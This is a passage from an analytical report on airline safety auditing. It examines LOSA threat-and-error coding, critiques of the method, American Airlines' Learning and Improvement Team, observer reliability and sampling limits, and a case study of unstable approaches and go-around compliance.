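- **Trap:** the crew detect the error and deal with it before it has consequences.
- **Exacerbate:** they detect it, but what they do or fail to do allows it to lead to something worse.
- **Fail to respond:** they do not notice it, or they notice and ignore it.

The observer records the outcome of an error separately. The error may be inconsequential, lead to another error or produce an undesired aircraft state, which is a position, speed, attitude or configuration that clearly and needlessly reduces the safety margin. In another FAA example, a first officer runs the descent checklist from memory. The captain notices and says nothing, but every setting turns out to be correct, so the outcome is inconsequential. The outcome would have been the same if the captain had trapped the error,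 so an airline that recorded only outcomes could not distinguish a crew that trapped an error from one that was lucky.

Crews can mitigate an undesired state by returning to safe flight, exacerbate it, or fail to respond to it. The result is recovery, a further error, or what ICAO calls an end state, which can be anything from a long landing to an accident.

The developers later changed these categories, and by 2008 Klinect was calling the manual's account of the model outdated. Merritt and Klinect reduced the five error types to three: aircraft handling, procedural and communication. They divided threats into environmental threats, such as weather and air traffic control, and airline threats, such as malfunctions and late paperwork. They defined a mismanaged threat as one linked to a crew error, and a mismanaged error as one linked to another error or an undesired state.

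Three of the original error types depend on why the crew erred, whether through intent, lack of skill or a poor decision. The newer types depend mostly on what the crew were doing at the time, which is easier to see from the jump seat. Merritt and Klinect did not give this as their reason for the change, and they continued to mark some errors as intentional. The LOSA Collaborative's *LOSA Description* still names the model as the primary measure for observations.

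### One invented flight, coded twice

In this invented example, an airliner is descending on autopilot with the first officer flying. The controller assigns a new runway late and clears the crew to descend to 3,000 feet. While the captain reprograms the flight computer for the new runway, the first officer mistakenly sets the autopilot to 4,000 feet.

In the first version, the captain looks up, compares the setting with the clearance and says "three thousand". The first officer corrects the setting as the aircraft passes 6,000 feet, and the crew lands normally.

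In the second version, the captain keeps working on the computer and does not check. The autopilot levels the aircraft at 4,000 feet. When the captain notices, the aircraft is seven nautical miles from the runway and about 1,700 feet above a normal three-degree glidepath. The crew descend at around 1,900 feet per minute, rejoin the glidepath at 1,000 feet and land safely.

The table shows how an observer might code each version. The numbers are from ICAO's 2002 code lists.

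| | Captain catches the error | Nobody catches the error |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Late runway change (50) | Late runway change (50) |
| First error | Wrong altitude dialled (235) | Wrong altitude dialled (235) |
| Detected by | Captain | Nobody |
| Response and outcome | Trap; inconsequential | Fail to respond; additional error |
| Second error | None | Failure to cross-check the altitude (234) |
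| Response and outcome | – | Fail to respond; undesired aircraft state |
| Undesired state | None | Vertical deviation (40); mitigated, recovered |
| Flight data | No event | High rate of descent |

Analysts with only flight data would learn nothing from the first version. Even if the recorder stored the autopilot setting, they would see it change from 4,000 to 3,000 feet without knowing which altitude the controller had given. The observer would record that a late runway change had led to a slip and that the captain's check had caught it.

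In the second version, the descent exceeds the limit of 1,700 feet per minute that Campbell gave for heights between 2,000 and 1,000 feet, so software would flag it. But the airline could not tell from the recording why the descent was steep, and might respond by giving pilots more training in managing descents. With the observer's account, it would have reason to look instead at how crews divide the work after a runway change and who checks the altitude while the other pilot is busy.

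Some of this coding is open to argument. By Merritt and Klinect's definition, the crew mismanaged the threat in both versions, because the runway change led to an error even in the version where the captain caught it. They would also class the wrong altitude as an aircraft handling error rather than a procedural one. They counted a wrong altitude that the cross-check misses as an undesired state, so in the second version they would log that state before the aircraft left its proper path. An observer might add a third error for continuing the approach, since the crew could have gone around.

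### Why the form includes threats that crews managed well

LOSA's developers added threats to the form because recording an error without its circumstances gave "only part of the story", as Merritt and Klinect put it. An airline cannot judge how well its crews handle late runway changes unless it also knows how often such changes cause no trouble. Errors by ten crews after a late runway change are alarming if only 12 crews had such a change, but much less so if 500 did.

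The same is true of errors that crews trap. Suppose crews dial a wrong altitude on 100 flights and catch it on 90, which leaves ten steep descents in the flight data. The next year the data show 20. Crews may be making twice as many slips and catching the same share, or they may be making the same number and catching only 80. In the first case the airline should look at what causes the slips, and in the second at how crew members check each other. The airline can tell which case it is in only if it also counts the trapped errors.

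ICAO also thought such records could be useful in training. If an observer writes down how a captain divided the work after a late runway change, trainers can use that example from their own airline.

### Why expertise is not enough

An airline with 300 flight descriptions needs codes to count what happened, even though an experienced pilot could describe a flight well without them. The counts are only possible if observers agree on what to record. One observer might consider a checklist run from memory a serious lapse, while another might do it every day and not think it worth mentioning. The second observer has a blind spot that ICAO called the normalization of deviance, and long experience may make it worse. A list of specific errors gives that observer a reason to record the lapse anyway.

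The codes also require observers to record each error, its detection and its outcome separately. Experts can easily assume that a crew flew well because the flight ended well, and separate records make them less likely to overlook an error that happened to do no harm.

Observers have to evaluate crews to fill in parts of the form, although the FAA says they simply record what happened. They can record a thunderstorm without evaluating anyone, but the ratings from 1 to 4 are evaluations, and so is a finding that a decision "unnecessarily" increased risk. Intent is especially hard to judge. The 2002 code lists have one number for deliberately failing to cross-check an altitude and another for doing so by mistake. In ICAO's completed sample form, the crew failed to check altitude changes during the climb, and the observer coded this as intentional because it had happened several times. That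 is a reasonable guess, but a crew can also forget the same check several times.

New observers use the codes imperfectly too, so the narrative matters more than the codes. Trainers tell them to "write the story of the flight" and leave difficult coding to the analysts. In the sample form, for example, the first officer forgot to set the markers on his airspeed indicator for take-off, and the error worksheet lists "nobody" as the person who detected this. According to the narrative, he noticed it himself during the take-off roll. Perhaps the observer thought that was too late to count. An analyst with only the codes would miss the discrepancy. Researchers can also use the narratives to recode old flights when they have new questions, which airlines that delete their detailed flight data cannot do.

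### From raw data to a repeat audit

Observers send their forms to a place that the pilots trust, often outside the airline. An analyst there reads every narrative, adds codes that the observer missed and corrects others. Three to five representatives of the airline and its pilots then join the analyst at a round table to check the list of threats and errors against the airline's manuals. They might find that an observer logged a missed callout as an error when no procedure required it, or coded a missed radio call as an incorrect reply. In the second version of the invented flight, they would delete the captain's failure to cross-check from the list if the airline had no rule requiring a cross-check.

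The round table makes the data consistent and makes bad news harder for managers to dismiss later. It also ties the count of procedural errors to the airline's own rules, so two airlines whose crews behave identically could have different error rates because one has stricter procedures. Comparing flight data events between airlines that set different limits raises a similar problem.

The final report is typically 60 pages long. It covers how often each kind of threat and error occurred, how well crews managed them, and how the airline compares with other, unnamed airlines. The airline also receives a log of every threat and error and the narrative of every flight, without the observers' names. A manager who finds a high rate of some error can read the narratives of the flights where it happened.

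ICAO wanted the report to present the facts and leave recommendations until people had digested those facts. The FAA expects an initial list of targets, such as fewer unstable approaches or a shorter checklist before departure. As a rough guide, it suggests that if 5% of crews omit a callout, the problem may lie with those crews, but if 50% omit it, the callout itself is probably badly designed or badly timed. The airline then tells its pilots what the audit found and what it will change. If pilots hear nothing, they will probably conclude that the audit was pointless and be less willing to take part in another.

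A repeat audit after two or three years shows whether the changes worked, if it covers enough flights. The FAA gives the example of an airline that cuts its rate of unstable approaches from 16% to 12% between audits and concludes that its changes succeeded. If each audit covered 300 flights, that would be a drop from 48 flights to 36. Even if nothing had changed, a difference at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in six. The FAA suggests tracking such targets between audits with flight data, which would also provide far more flights to compare. Airlines can now also run the audit continuously, as the LOSA Collaborative's *Continuous vs. Snapshot LOSA* describes.

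## What observers found, and how far their findings can be trusted

In 1999 Helmreich and colleagues published results from three airlines, two American and one foreign, where LOSA observers had counted threats and errors. The first three rows of this table come from those results. The last row is the number of errors multiplied by the share that had consequences, meaning they led to another error or to an undesired aircraft state.

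| Per flight | Airline A | Airline B | Airline C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 3.3 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Errors | 0.86 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Share of errors with consequences | 18% | 25% | 7% |
| Errors with consequences | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.18 |

Airline C's crews made the most errors, almost three times as many as Airline A's, but few were consequential. Airline C's crews made about one consequential error every six flights, close to Airline A's rate. Airline B's crews made fewer errors than C's but nearly three times as many consequential ones, which a manager who saw only the error counts would miss.

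The table does not show why. Airline C's crews may have been very good at catching mistakes, or its rules may have been stricter, so that observers logged more trivial departures from them. Conditions also differed, since Airline A's crews met eight times as many threats as C's. C's crews made about six errors per threat, so most of their errors probably had nothing to do with threats. The paper does not give the number of flights for each column, and the small gap between A and C in the last row could easily be chance.

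### The larger archive and a regional airline

By 2006 Merritt and Klinect had data on 4,532 flights from the 25 most recent audits. Crews met an average of 4.2 threats and made about three errors per flight. Only 20% of flights had no observable error. Crews dealt with 90% of threats without making an error as a result. A quarter of all errors led to something worse, and about a third of flights had at least one undesired aircraft state.

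Most of these errors were minor, which helps explain how such high error rates can coexist with roughly one accident per million flights. Half of the errors were procedural, such as a missed callout, but these made up less than a quarter of the errors that led to further trouble. Aircraft handling errors, such as setting the wrong altitude, were a third of the total but three quarters of those that led to further trouble. Based on these shares, more than half of handling errors led to further trouble, compared with about 12% of procedural errors.

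An airline with limited training time might therefore start with handling errors. But part of the difference comes from overlapping categories. Merritt and Klinect listed speed deviations in manual flying as handling errors and speed deviations as undesired states, so an observer could easily record one event as both.

They also argued that results from different airlines could be pooled into industry averages because every audit had passed the same quality checks. Helmreich and colleagues had warned in 1999 that the database could not represent industry norms because airlines differed so much. That warning still seems right, because the airlines that chose to have an audit may not be typical of those that did not, even if shared checks make the coding more uniform.

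One small audit outside the big jet airlines gave similar figures for threats. *Regional Airline Line Operations Safety Audit* (Eames-Brown, 2007) describes 57 flights by 30 crews at Regional Express, an Australian airline formed by merging two companies with different procedures. Its managers wanted to know which of those differences remained in the cockpit. Observers recorded 281 threats, or 4.9 per flight, with at least one on every flight. Air traffic control and bad weather each caused threats on 54% of flights, and problems with ground staff and loading did so on 46%.

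Eames-Brown, the airline's safety manager, published no error counts, so outsiders can see what the crews faced but not how well they coped. The airline later reviewed its pilot training and checking, but without error figures from before and after, outsiders cannot tell whether the audit made its flights safer.

### The French critique

The most thorough outside review of LOSA came from LOSANGE, a project that France's civil aviation authority set up to decide what to tell French airlines about the method. Joseph and Moulin (2005), in *State of the Art LOSA*, reviewed the published documents and interviewed experts. They liked the threat and error management model's simplicity and its attention to how crews recover from errors, but doubted that an observer could apply it reliably.

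They argued that the Texas researchers had built the model from accidents and incidents. An investigator who knows how a flight ended can easily arrange events into an error, a consequence and a recovery. An observer has to identify this sequence while it is happening. One action by a pilot may address several earlier problems at once, or it may be part of a plan that the observer knows nothing about. Helmreich and colleagues said instead that they had based their models on LOSA data from three airlines. Whichever account is right, observers face the same practical difficulty of deciding what caused what.

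Joseph and Moulin's second objection was that the model classifies what happened and not how. If a pilot uses the wrong phrase on the radio, an observer could record a communication error, a procedural error, a lack of proficiency or, if the pilot did it on purpose, a deliberate violation. To choose between these, the observer has to know what the pilot knew and intended, so Joseph and Moulin thought observers needed to ask. The counts of intentional errors are therefore the least trustworthy part of the early results. The three broader error types that replaced the original five avoid some of this problem, but observers still have to guess when they mark an error as intentional.

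Joseph and Moulin also objected to treating an ignored error as a failure. A busy pilot who notices a harmless slip may sensibly leave it alone to save attention for something more important. The archive figures give this some support. Crews failed to notice or respond to about 45% of errors, but only 25% of all errors led to anything worse, so at least 20% of all errors got no response and did no harm. The figures don't separate the errors crews judged harmless from the ones they missed. Merritt and Klinect accepted that crews sometimes do nothing because they believe an error is inconsequential, and they defined an ignored error as mismanaged only if it leads to something worse.

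One of the French criticisms was mistaken. Joseph and Moulin wrote that the model implies external threats always cause errors. Helmreich and colleagues had said plainly that crews also err without any outside cause, and in the archive only about 30% of undesired states were traced to a mismanaged threat.

As a remedy, they proposed a careful conversation with the pilots after each flight. LOSA's developers had ruled this out because they did not want the audit to feel like a line check. Joseph and Moulin reported that the developers also thought pilots' remarks might contaminate the data. The developers cited psychological research on how later information distorts what witnesses remember. A pilot's explanation may be a rationalisation, but an observer's guess about the pilot's intentions is hardly more objective. The stronger reason against a debriefing is that crews who expect one may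 fly differently. An airline could test this by telling half its crews in advance that the observer would ask questions afterwards, and comparing the errors observed in the two groups.

Almost all the evidence on LOSA comes from people with a stake in it. Joseph and Moulin found that most of the available documents came from the University of Texas and that few were critical. At the 2008 ICAO seminar, Klinect cited his own doctoral dissertation, which an FAA reading list describes as unpublished, as the source for LOSA's validation. By then he was chief executive of the company that runs the audits, and that company also analysed the Regional Express data. These interests don't make the findings wrong, and the developers know the method best, but they also chose which results to publish. The French reviewers had interests of their own, since their project was meant to suggest adaptations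 of LOSA and alternatives to it.

### Counting what goes well

Joseph and Moulin wanted observers to classify errors better, but Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, objects to counting errors at all. He regards an error as a judgement that someone makes about an action, usually by comparing it with a procedure or with what happened next, so a count depends on the observer's standards as well as on what the crew did. Even an accurate count would reveal little about what keeps most flights safe. Kwasny and Kerrick (2021), in *AA Learning and Improvement Team (LIT)*, quoted his view that safety is about "the presence of capacities" and not "the absence of negatives".

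The three-airline table supports Dekker's criticism of error totals, because an airline's total was a poor guide to how many of its errors had consequences. It gives less support to his criticism of counting in general, because the share of errors with consequences also came from observers' counts. Continental Airlines' first audit revealed problems with checklists, and the airline later reported a 70% fall in approaches that did not meet its criteria. Error counts can be useful if an airline uses them to find problems and not as a score.

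In 2018 American Airlines started a Learning and Improvement Team (LIT) to try to record the capacities that crews use to keep a flight going well. Its observers sit on the jump seat and write down what crews do. The team drew on "Safety-II", an idea associated with the safety scientist Erik Hollnagel, which holds that organisations should study why work usually succeeds. The airline's *Charting a New Approach* (2021) gives the results from the team's first 100 flights.

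Observers sorted each useful action under one of four "potentials": learn, plan, adapt and coordinate. Within these they chose from 27 more specific "proficiencies", such as sharing knowledge or asking the other pilot for help. They also recorded who acted first and whether the crew were responding to a "pressure", which is similar to a threat in LOSA. The final dataset had 2,052 actions, or about 20 per flight.

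In 58% of cases the observer saw no pressure that might have prompted the action. A crew might, for example, discuss a lesson from an earlier flight while nothing was going wrong. LOSA observers can describe this in their narratives, but worksheets organised around threats, errors and undesired states have no natural place for it. When crews were responding to a pressure, it was most often air traffic control or the weather, which were also the two most common threats across more than 3,000 of the airline's LOSA observations.

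Counts of good behaviour had some of the same weaknesses as counts of errors. Coordination made up about half of the actions and learning only 7%. The team pointed out that observers can hear two pilots coordinating but often cannot see them learning, so it did not conclude that pilots seldom learn. Joseph and Moulin had made the same point about LOSA, where the errors that observers record most often may just be the easiest to see. The totals also depended on how the team edited the data. It removed 110 entries because the crews had only followed standard procedures, and gained about 500 by dividing long descriptions into separate actions.

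In the most puzzling result, observers recorded the fewest useful actions when the first officer flew and the captain monitored, even though captains tended to prefer this arrangement. In a survey of 102 of the airline's pilots, 38% thought the crew performed better when they themselves were monitoring, while 14% preferred to be flying. Captains favoured monitoring by more than five to one.

Part of the gap comes from the coding, which counted the captain as the flying pilot during all ground operations. Observers recorded 44% of the actions during those operations, and the differences between roles were smaller in the air. A captain with time to watch may also have less to fix. If so, more recorded actions would not mean a better crew, just as more errors did not mean more consequential errors at Airline C.

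LIT also interviews pilots, whereas LOSA's developers avoided interviewing crews about their errors. In separate 30- to 60-minute conversations, facilitators ask pilots how they handle unusual situations and why. Only eight pilots had taken part by the end of 2019. These interviews can show how pilots think about their work, but observers cannot use them to learn what a crew intended on a particular flight, because the interviews are not about the observed flights.

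American Airlines has used examples from LIT in training and presented them to its check pilots. First Officer Bogomir Glavan, a member of the team, told Informa Markets (2021) that the team was perhaps "starting to scratch the surface" of measuring an airline's culture. That is a fair description, because the published results show that observers can record successful behaviour in a structured way, but not that flights became safer as a result.

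The wider industry has taken up the idea. The Flight Safety Foundation promotes it as "Learning from All Operations", and in a July 2021 white paper urged airlines to analyse routine operations as well as hazardous events. Coville, Guruswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Resilience and Human Variability Within Aviation Safety*, noted that the FAA had met its 2008 goal of halving the fatality rate by 2025, and argued that further improvement would need complementary methods. Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026) adds machine learning and language processing to the tools airlines might use. These publications make a reasonable case for studying successful flights, but there is still no comparison of safety between airlines that do this and airlines that don't.

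### Whether observers agree

A count means little if two observers would have recorded the same flight differently. Joseph and Moulin found few details of how LOSA trainers taught observers to record flights consistently. LIT published some figures from four of its observers, who separately coded the same two anonymised flight reports.

| What they coded | All four agreed | At least three agreed |
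|---|---|---|
| Phase of flight | 52% | 100% |
| Potential | 48% | 87% |
| Proficiency | 27% | 42% |
| Pressure | 30% | 57% |

The team called this agreement "surprisingly high", given that two of the observers had only two or three months' experience. But it looks low for data that an airline wants to count. In more than half the cases, no more than two observers chose the same proficiency. All four gave the same phase of flight only about half the time, although the phase should be one of the easiest things to identify. The two experienced observers agreed almost every time, which suggests that practice helps. They had also worked together for years, so they may share habits that other competent observers don't have.

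The team then wrote a codebook with examples and introduced formal training. After that, reviewers had to correct only about 15% of new observers' codes, and American Airlines reported much better agreement among five observers but gave no figures.

Even perfect agreement in this exercise would show only that observers interpret a written account the same way, not that they would have noticed the same things in the cockpit. Two of the original LIT observers, who had come from the airline's LOSA programme, said it took them about six months to stop looking mainly for errors. A LOSA observer who helped clean the data thought nobody could do both kinds of observation on one flight. These are impressions from a few people, but they suggest that training strongly affects what an observer notices. The team recruited its later observers from outside LOSA.

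Instructors in simulators have done better. FAA's *Reliability of CRM Evaluations* lists an agreement of 0.86, on a scale where 1 is perfect, for trained evaluators giving overall marks for crew resource management. But they were marking prepared events they knew were coming, whereas a LOSA observer has to spot an unexpected lapse during a real flight and decide whether it counts.

An airline might value differences between its observers as well as agreement. In *Should we pursue inter-rater reliability or diversity?* (2013), Weber, Roth, Dekker and colleagues studied how experienced pilots reason when they assess others, and asked whether differences between assessors might be worth keeping. Two observers who notice different things will together understand a flight better than two who notice the same things, but an airline needs its observers to agree if it wants to compare this year's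 error rate with last year's.

LOSA's round table can delete a false error, but the analyst can recover a real error that the observer missed only if it appears in the narrative. Eames-Brown therefore described the observed error rate as a conservative estimate. That is probably right for errors in general, but a count of deliberate errors could be too high if observers misread crews' intentions.

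### Whether crews behave normally when watched

LOSA's developers worried from the start that pilots would give an "angel performance" for the observer. Klinect told the ICAO seminar that the aim was to get as close as possible to natural behaviour, and he did not claim that an observer has no effect.

Crews break rules in front of observers. At one airline studied by Helmreich and colleagues, intentional non-compliance made up between 17% and 53% of observed errors, depending on the fleet. Observers may have misjudged intent in some of these cases, but it is hard to believe they did so in most. Pilots trying to impress the observer would surely have followed procedures such as reading the checklist.

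This is good evidence that crews are not putting on a complete act, but it does not show that they behave exactly as they would unobserved. Pilots have no reason to hide a shortcut they have come to see as normal, but they may avoid doing things they know are wrong while an observer is present, and those would then be missing from the data. Helmreich and colleagues also advised airlines to be non-punitive about errors "but not toward intentional non-compliance". The audit agreement rules out discipline for anything the observer sees, but a pilot who had heard the broader advice might still hesitate to break a rule on purpose in front of one.

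Refusals are too rare to distort the results much. If one crew in a hundred refuses and observers find a problem on 5% of the other flights, the true rate would be about 6% even if every crew that refused had the problem.

An airline could use flight data to measure part of the observer's effect, by comparing the rate of exceedances on observed flights with the rate on similar flights without an observer. Under LOSA's confidentiality rules, observers do not write down flight numbers or dates, which makes it difficult to match their flights to the data. A trusted third party could perhaps do the matching and release only the totals. Even then, the comparison would cover only behaviour that affects the recorded parameters, and an observer might well have more effect on how pilots talk to each other than on how they fly.

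### What a sample of 300 flights can miss

Observers watch only a small part of an airline's flying, so they will usually miss rare events. If something happens on one flight in 1,000, an audit of 300 randomly chosen flights has only about a 26% chance (1 − 0.999^300) of including even one case. If observers see none, the airline has learned very little about whether the problem exists.

A larger audit would be more likely to catch rare events, but it would be expensive. An airline would need to observe about 3,000 flights to have a 95% chance of seeing an event that occurs on one flight in 1,000. Joseph and Moulin cited an estimate of roughly €350,000 for an audit, or about €1,200 a flight if the audit covers 300. At that rate, 3,000 flights would cost about €3.5 million. The airline would also need 200 trained observers if each were limited to 15 flights.

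Flight data monitoring is far better suited to rare events. An airline that has 300,000 flights a year and analyses 94% of them, as British Airways did, would expect to record about 280 cases of the same event. It would find them only if the event affects the stored parameters and someone has written a rule to detect it.

Observers can learn more about common problems. If something goes wrong on 5% of flights, observers on 300 flights should see about 15 cases and can describe what led to each one.

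## Unstable approaches: the same problem seen in flight data, from the jump seat and in surveys

Unstable approaches happen often enough for LOSA observers to see them. Airlines define them mostly by speed, height and position, so software can also count them in flight data. Researchers have surveyed thousands of pilots about why they land anyway after an unstable approach. Few other problems allow such a direct comparison of flight data, observation and surveys.

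The usual definition of a stable approach comes from the Flight Safety Foundation's 2000 guidance, reprinted in the Foundation's study *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017). An aircraft must be stable by 1,000 feet above the airport when the crew are flying on instruments, and by 500 feet in good visibility. A stable aircraft is on the correct path, needs only small corrections, has its landing gear and flaps set for landing, and is descending at no more than 1,000 feet per minute. Its speed must be between the reference landing speed and 20 knots above it. Engine power must be appropriate, and the crew must have finished their briefings and checklists. If an approach is unstable below the relevant height, the crew must immediately go around, which means breaking off the landing and climbing away.

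### How often crews break the rule

Crews rarely follow this rule. Blajev and Curtis reported that 3.5–4% of approaches are unstable and that crews continue 95–97% of those to a landing. They took these figures from three earlier conference presentations, including one by James Klinect on 20,000 LOSA observations, and did not give a separate rate for each source. Airlines that tracked their own compliance told Blajev and Curtis privately that crews went around on 3–5% of unstable approaches, though a couple of airlines said their go-around rate was close to 100%.

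The count of unstable approaches depends on how many criteria an approach must fail to be included. Most airlines require a go-around if the aircraft fails a single criterion. But airlines told Blajev and Curtis that their software reported an approach only if it failed more than one, and an FAA data-sharing programme counted only those that failed more than two. These counts leave out many approaches on which the rule required a go-around. If crews are more likely to go around when an approach fails several criteria, true compliance may be even lower than 3%.

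These settings may also influence pilots. Blajev and Curtis asked why crews should worry about a slightly unstable approach if their managers had chosen not to hear about it.

The study's claim that go-arounds could prevent 54% of all accidents is less secure. The figure appears to be 83% of the 65% of accidents that happen during approach and landing. But the 83% came from a study of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, and these made up only 33% of accidents. Applying the 83% to excursions alone gives about 27% of all accidents. The 54% may still be right, because Blajev and Curtis elsewhere cite an analysis that puts the preventable share of all approach and landing accidents above 80%. A NASA paper, *Development of Possible Go-Around Criteria for Transport Aircraft*, repeats the 54% but derives it from the same runway excursion study, so it adds no independent support.

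### What observers saw

At these rates, Klinect's 20,000 observations should include 700 to 800 unstable approaches, of which crews abandoned perhaps 20 to 40. Observers sat behind these crews and could hear things that flight data do not record, such as whether the monitoring pilot mentioned the excess speed, whether anyone said "go around" and what the other pilot replied.

Blajev and Curtis used the LOSA archive only for its rates. They did not report what the observed crews said or how many called for a go-around, and relied on a survey for that. Several hundred narratives written within hours of each flight would probably be better evidence than pilots' memories of events from, on average, about three years earlier. The narratives might be uneven, since observers were not writing them to answer this question, but researchers could at least count the calls that observers recorded.

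The rates are some evidence about whether observers change how crews fly. If the LOSA figure falls within the published range, crews landed from at least 95% of unstable approaches while an observer on the jump seat took notes. They apparently saw little reason to hide this, as with the other rules that crews break in front of observers.

### Why pilots say they continue

The Foundation commissioned a consultancy, the Presage Group, to study the psychology of these decisions. A total of 2,340 pilots completed its online survey, about a third of those who visited the site. Each described the last unstable approach they had continued or the last go-around they had flown.

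About half of the pilots had experienced both in the previous five years. The researchers randomly chose which of the two each of these pilots would describe, so that the comparison would not simply be between cautious pilots and bold ones. The resulting groups were 16% and 36% of the whole sample, a gap that even odds would not produce. The researchers may have used unequal odds, or more of the pilots asked about a go-around may have dropped out, in which case the groups might no longer be comparable.

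| Among pilots who had done both | Described a go-around | Described continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Good visibility | 73% | 85% |
| Wind shear | 20% | 13% |
| Contaminated runway | 12% | 6% |
| Rated the instability as risky (1–6) | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Should not have made that decision (1–6) | 1.4 | 4.2 |

Pilots who described continuing an unstable approach also scored lower on seven of nine measures of awareness, such as whether they had a gut feeling of danger. Blajev and Curtis concluded that poor awareness leads pilots to underestimate the risk. But the random choice determined only which event a pilot described, and the continued approaches took place in better conditions. These pilots may have sensed less danger because there was less of it. They may also have remembered the approach as less alarming because they landed safely.

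The last row of the table supports Blajev and Curtis, because the pilots who had continued tended to think afterwards that they should not have. Most still described the landing as normal. Some pilots probably misjudged a dangerous approach and others correctly judged a mild one, but the survey cannot show how many did each.

The survey's best evidence about communication is that 56% of pilots describing a go-around remembered someone prompting the crew to make one, compared with 13% of those describing a continued approach. Speaking up may well cause go-arounds, though people may also speak up more when an approach looks worse. Of the randomly assigned pilots who described continuing, 46% said they had discussed going around, so discussion alone was often not enough. The two randomly assigned groups were almost equally willing, in general, to challenge a colleague.

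Pilots who had continued an unstable approach reported that company pressure to land had little influence on them, rating it about 1.3 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 2.7 for their own experience. People are not always aware of the pressures on them, so this is weak evidence that pressure didn't matter.

In a second experiment, researchers asked pilots when they personally would go around, regardless of their airline's policy. They randomly varied the wind, runway length and braking conditions in an imaginary flight, and asked how large a deviation pilots would accept at different heights. Poor braking made a particularly large difference. Pilots generally thought they should be on the correct path by about 800 feet but could still correct their speed and rate of descent at around 500 feet. The official rule for flying on instruments requires all three by 1,000 feet.

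Blajev and Curtis's conclusion that pilots regard the criteria as unrealistic goes further than their own figures. Even pilots who had continued an unstable approach rated their agreement with their company's policies on unstable approaches and go-arounds at an average of about 4.2 to 4.4 out of 6, which leans towards agreement. The experiment is better evidence that many pilots would set the limit lower, but a pilot can agree with a policy in general and still think one of its limits is too strict.

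Managers knew little about the problem. Of the 128 managers in a parallel survey, 116 worked for airlines with flight data programmes, but only 54 of these reported a compliance rate from their data. The rates they reported averaged 44%, while the industry's rate was about 3%. A few may have worked for unusually compliant airlines, which the researchers could not check, but most were probably wrong about figures their own airlines could have produced.

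### Whether to change the rule

Blajev and Curtis proposed lowering the height at which a go-around becomes compulsory to 300 feet in all weather. Crews would aim to have the gear and flaps set by 1,000 feet and to be fully stable by 500 feet, but could continue past either height if they could still be stable by the next. The proposal was stricter about speed, halving the permitted excess to 10 knots.

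The proposal would also change the monitoring pilot's callouts. Under many procedures he speaks only if something is wrong, so his silence can mean that all is well, that he has missed the problem or that he is reluctant to contradict the captain. He would instead announce at every height whether the aircraft was stable. Below 500 feet, if he could not say "stabilized," he would have to call for a go-around or state the condition that required one. Blajev and Curtis thought automatic warnings might work better still, since they don't depend on a pilot's willingness to contradict the captain.

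Their main argument for a lower limit was that go-arounds carry risks of their own. Crews reported that one in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's performance limits. Suppose 400 of every 10,000 approaches are unstable. At 3% compliance, crews go around from 12 of them, and about one of these go-arounds has such an outcome. At full compliance, crews would go around from all 400, and about 40 would have such an outcome. The extra go-arounds could easily be worth the risk on dangerous approaches, but perhaps not when the aircraft is a few knots too fast at 900 feet on the approach to a long, dry runway.

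They also calculated whether 300 feet leaves enough room. In their extreme case, the engines are idling, the aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second), and the engines take eight seconds to deliver the thrust needed to climb. The aircraft would lose 200 feet, leaving 100. This pessimistically assumes that the descent does not slow until the eight seconds are up. But it allows no time for the crew to decide, and four seconds of hesitation would use up the remaining 100 feet.

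Low compliance is also used to argue against relaxing the rule. *Normalization of Deviance* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reported that United Airlines compared casual non-compliance with the criteria to the risks NASA accepted before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch. On this view, thousands of safe landings by crews who broke the rule are a poor reason to change it, because NASA's earlier launches had succeeded too. Crews who have learned to treat 1,000 and 500 feet as flexible might treat 300 feet the same way, with only about 26 seconds left before touchdown at a normal rate of descent. And if a couple of airlines really have compliance near 100%, it is at least possible to enforce a go-around policy.

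Neither side had the most important number, which is how much more dangerous it is to continue a particular kind of unstable approach than to go around from it. Blajev and Curtis acknowledged that they had not sorted unstable approaches by objective risk, and listed balancing the risks of continuing and going around as future work. Their reviewers sensibly recommended an operational trial before the Foundation adopted the new limits. A few weeks after the report came out, Flight Safety Foundation's *Go Around Decision Making & Execution Project* (2017) asked an ICAO regional safety group for airlines' feedback on its recommendations.

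In later research, the NASA paper looked at possible new criteria for going around, while Carroll (2020), in *Examining Unstable Approach Predictors Using Flight Data Monitoring Information*, looked for ways to predict unstable approaches. Prediction could help crews avoid having to decide whether to go around, but it would not catch every dangerous landing. In the Foundation's 16-year study, 52% of runway excursions on landing followed a stable approach.

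### Continental's 70% reduction

Continental Airlines is the standard example of an airline whose audit led to fewer unstable approaches, but published accounts differ on the size of the reduction. Klinect and colleagues quoted a 2002 article by Captain Don Gunther, who compared the airline's 1996 and 2000 audits and reported a 70% reduction in approaches that did not meet the airline's criteria. In his May 2006 slides, *Threat & Error Management for Flight Test*, Gunther reported a 70% reduction in checklist errors and a 60% reduction in unstable approaches, the latter "confirmed by FOQA data".

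Helmreich and colleagues had already written in 1999 that an unnamed airline had reduced unstable approaches by 70% by changing its approach procedures. That figure cannot come from an audit in 2000. It may belong to another airline, or Continental may have measured an earlier fall in some other way. The Texas group was working closely with Continental, and the 1999 paper credits a Continental captain with helping to develop the threat and error models, but this does not identify the airline.

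None of these accounts gives the number of flights behind the percentage, which matters more than the exact figure. If each audit had covered 300 flights and 4% of approaches in the first had been unstable, a fall of about 70% would be a drop from 12 cases to four. A difference at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 7% of the time if nothing had changed. A higher starting rate or more flights would make chance a much less likely explanation.

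A before-and-after comparison also cannot show what caused a change. Between the audits, Continental set targets, made major changes across the organisation and trained every pilot in error management. Controllers, routes and aircraft may also have changed. Pilots taught the ideas behind LOSA would have known better what the observers in the second audit were looking for, and might have flown more carefully in front of them.

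Flight data could rule out this last explanation, because recorders also run when no observer is present. Gunther's mention of FOQA is therefore the most valuable part of the evidence, but his slides give no flight data figures to support it. Unless Continental had more recorders than the 15 in the FAA's demonstration project, its baseline data from 1996 also covered only a small part of its flying.

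Together, the accounts make it likely that unstable approaches became considerably less common at Continental. To find out whether the training was responsible, the airline could have trained one fleet a year before another and compared their flight data during that year.

### IranAir's comparison of three methods

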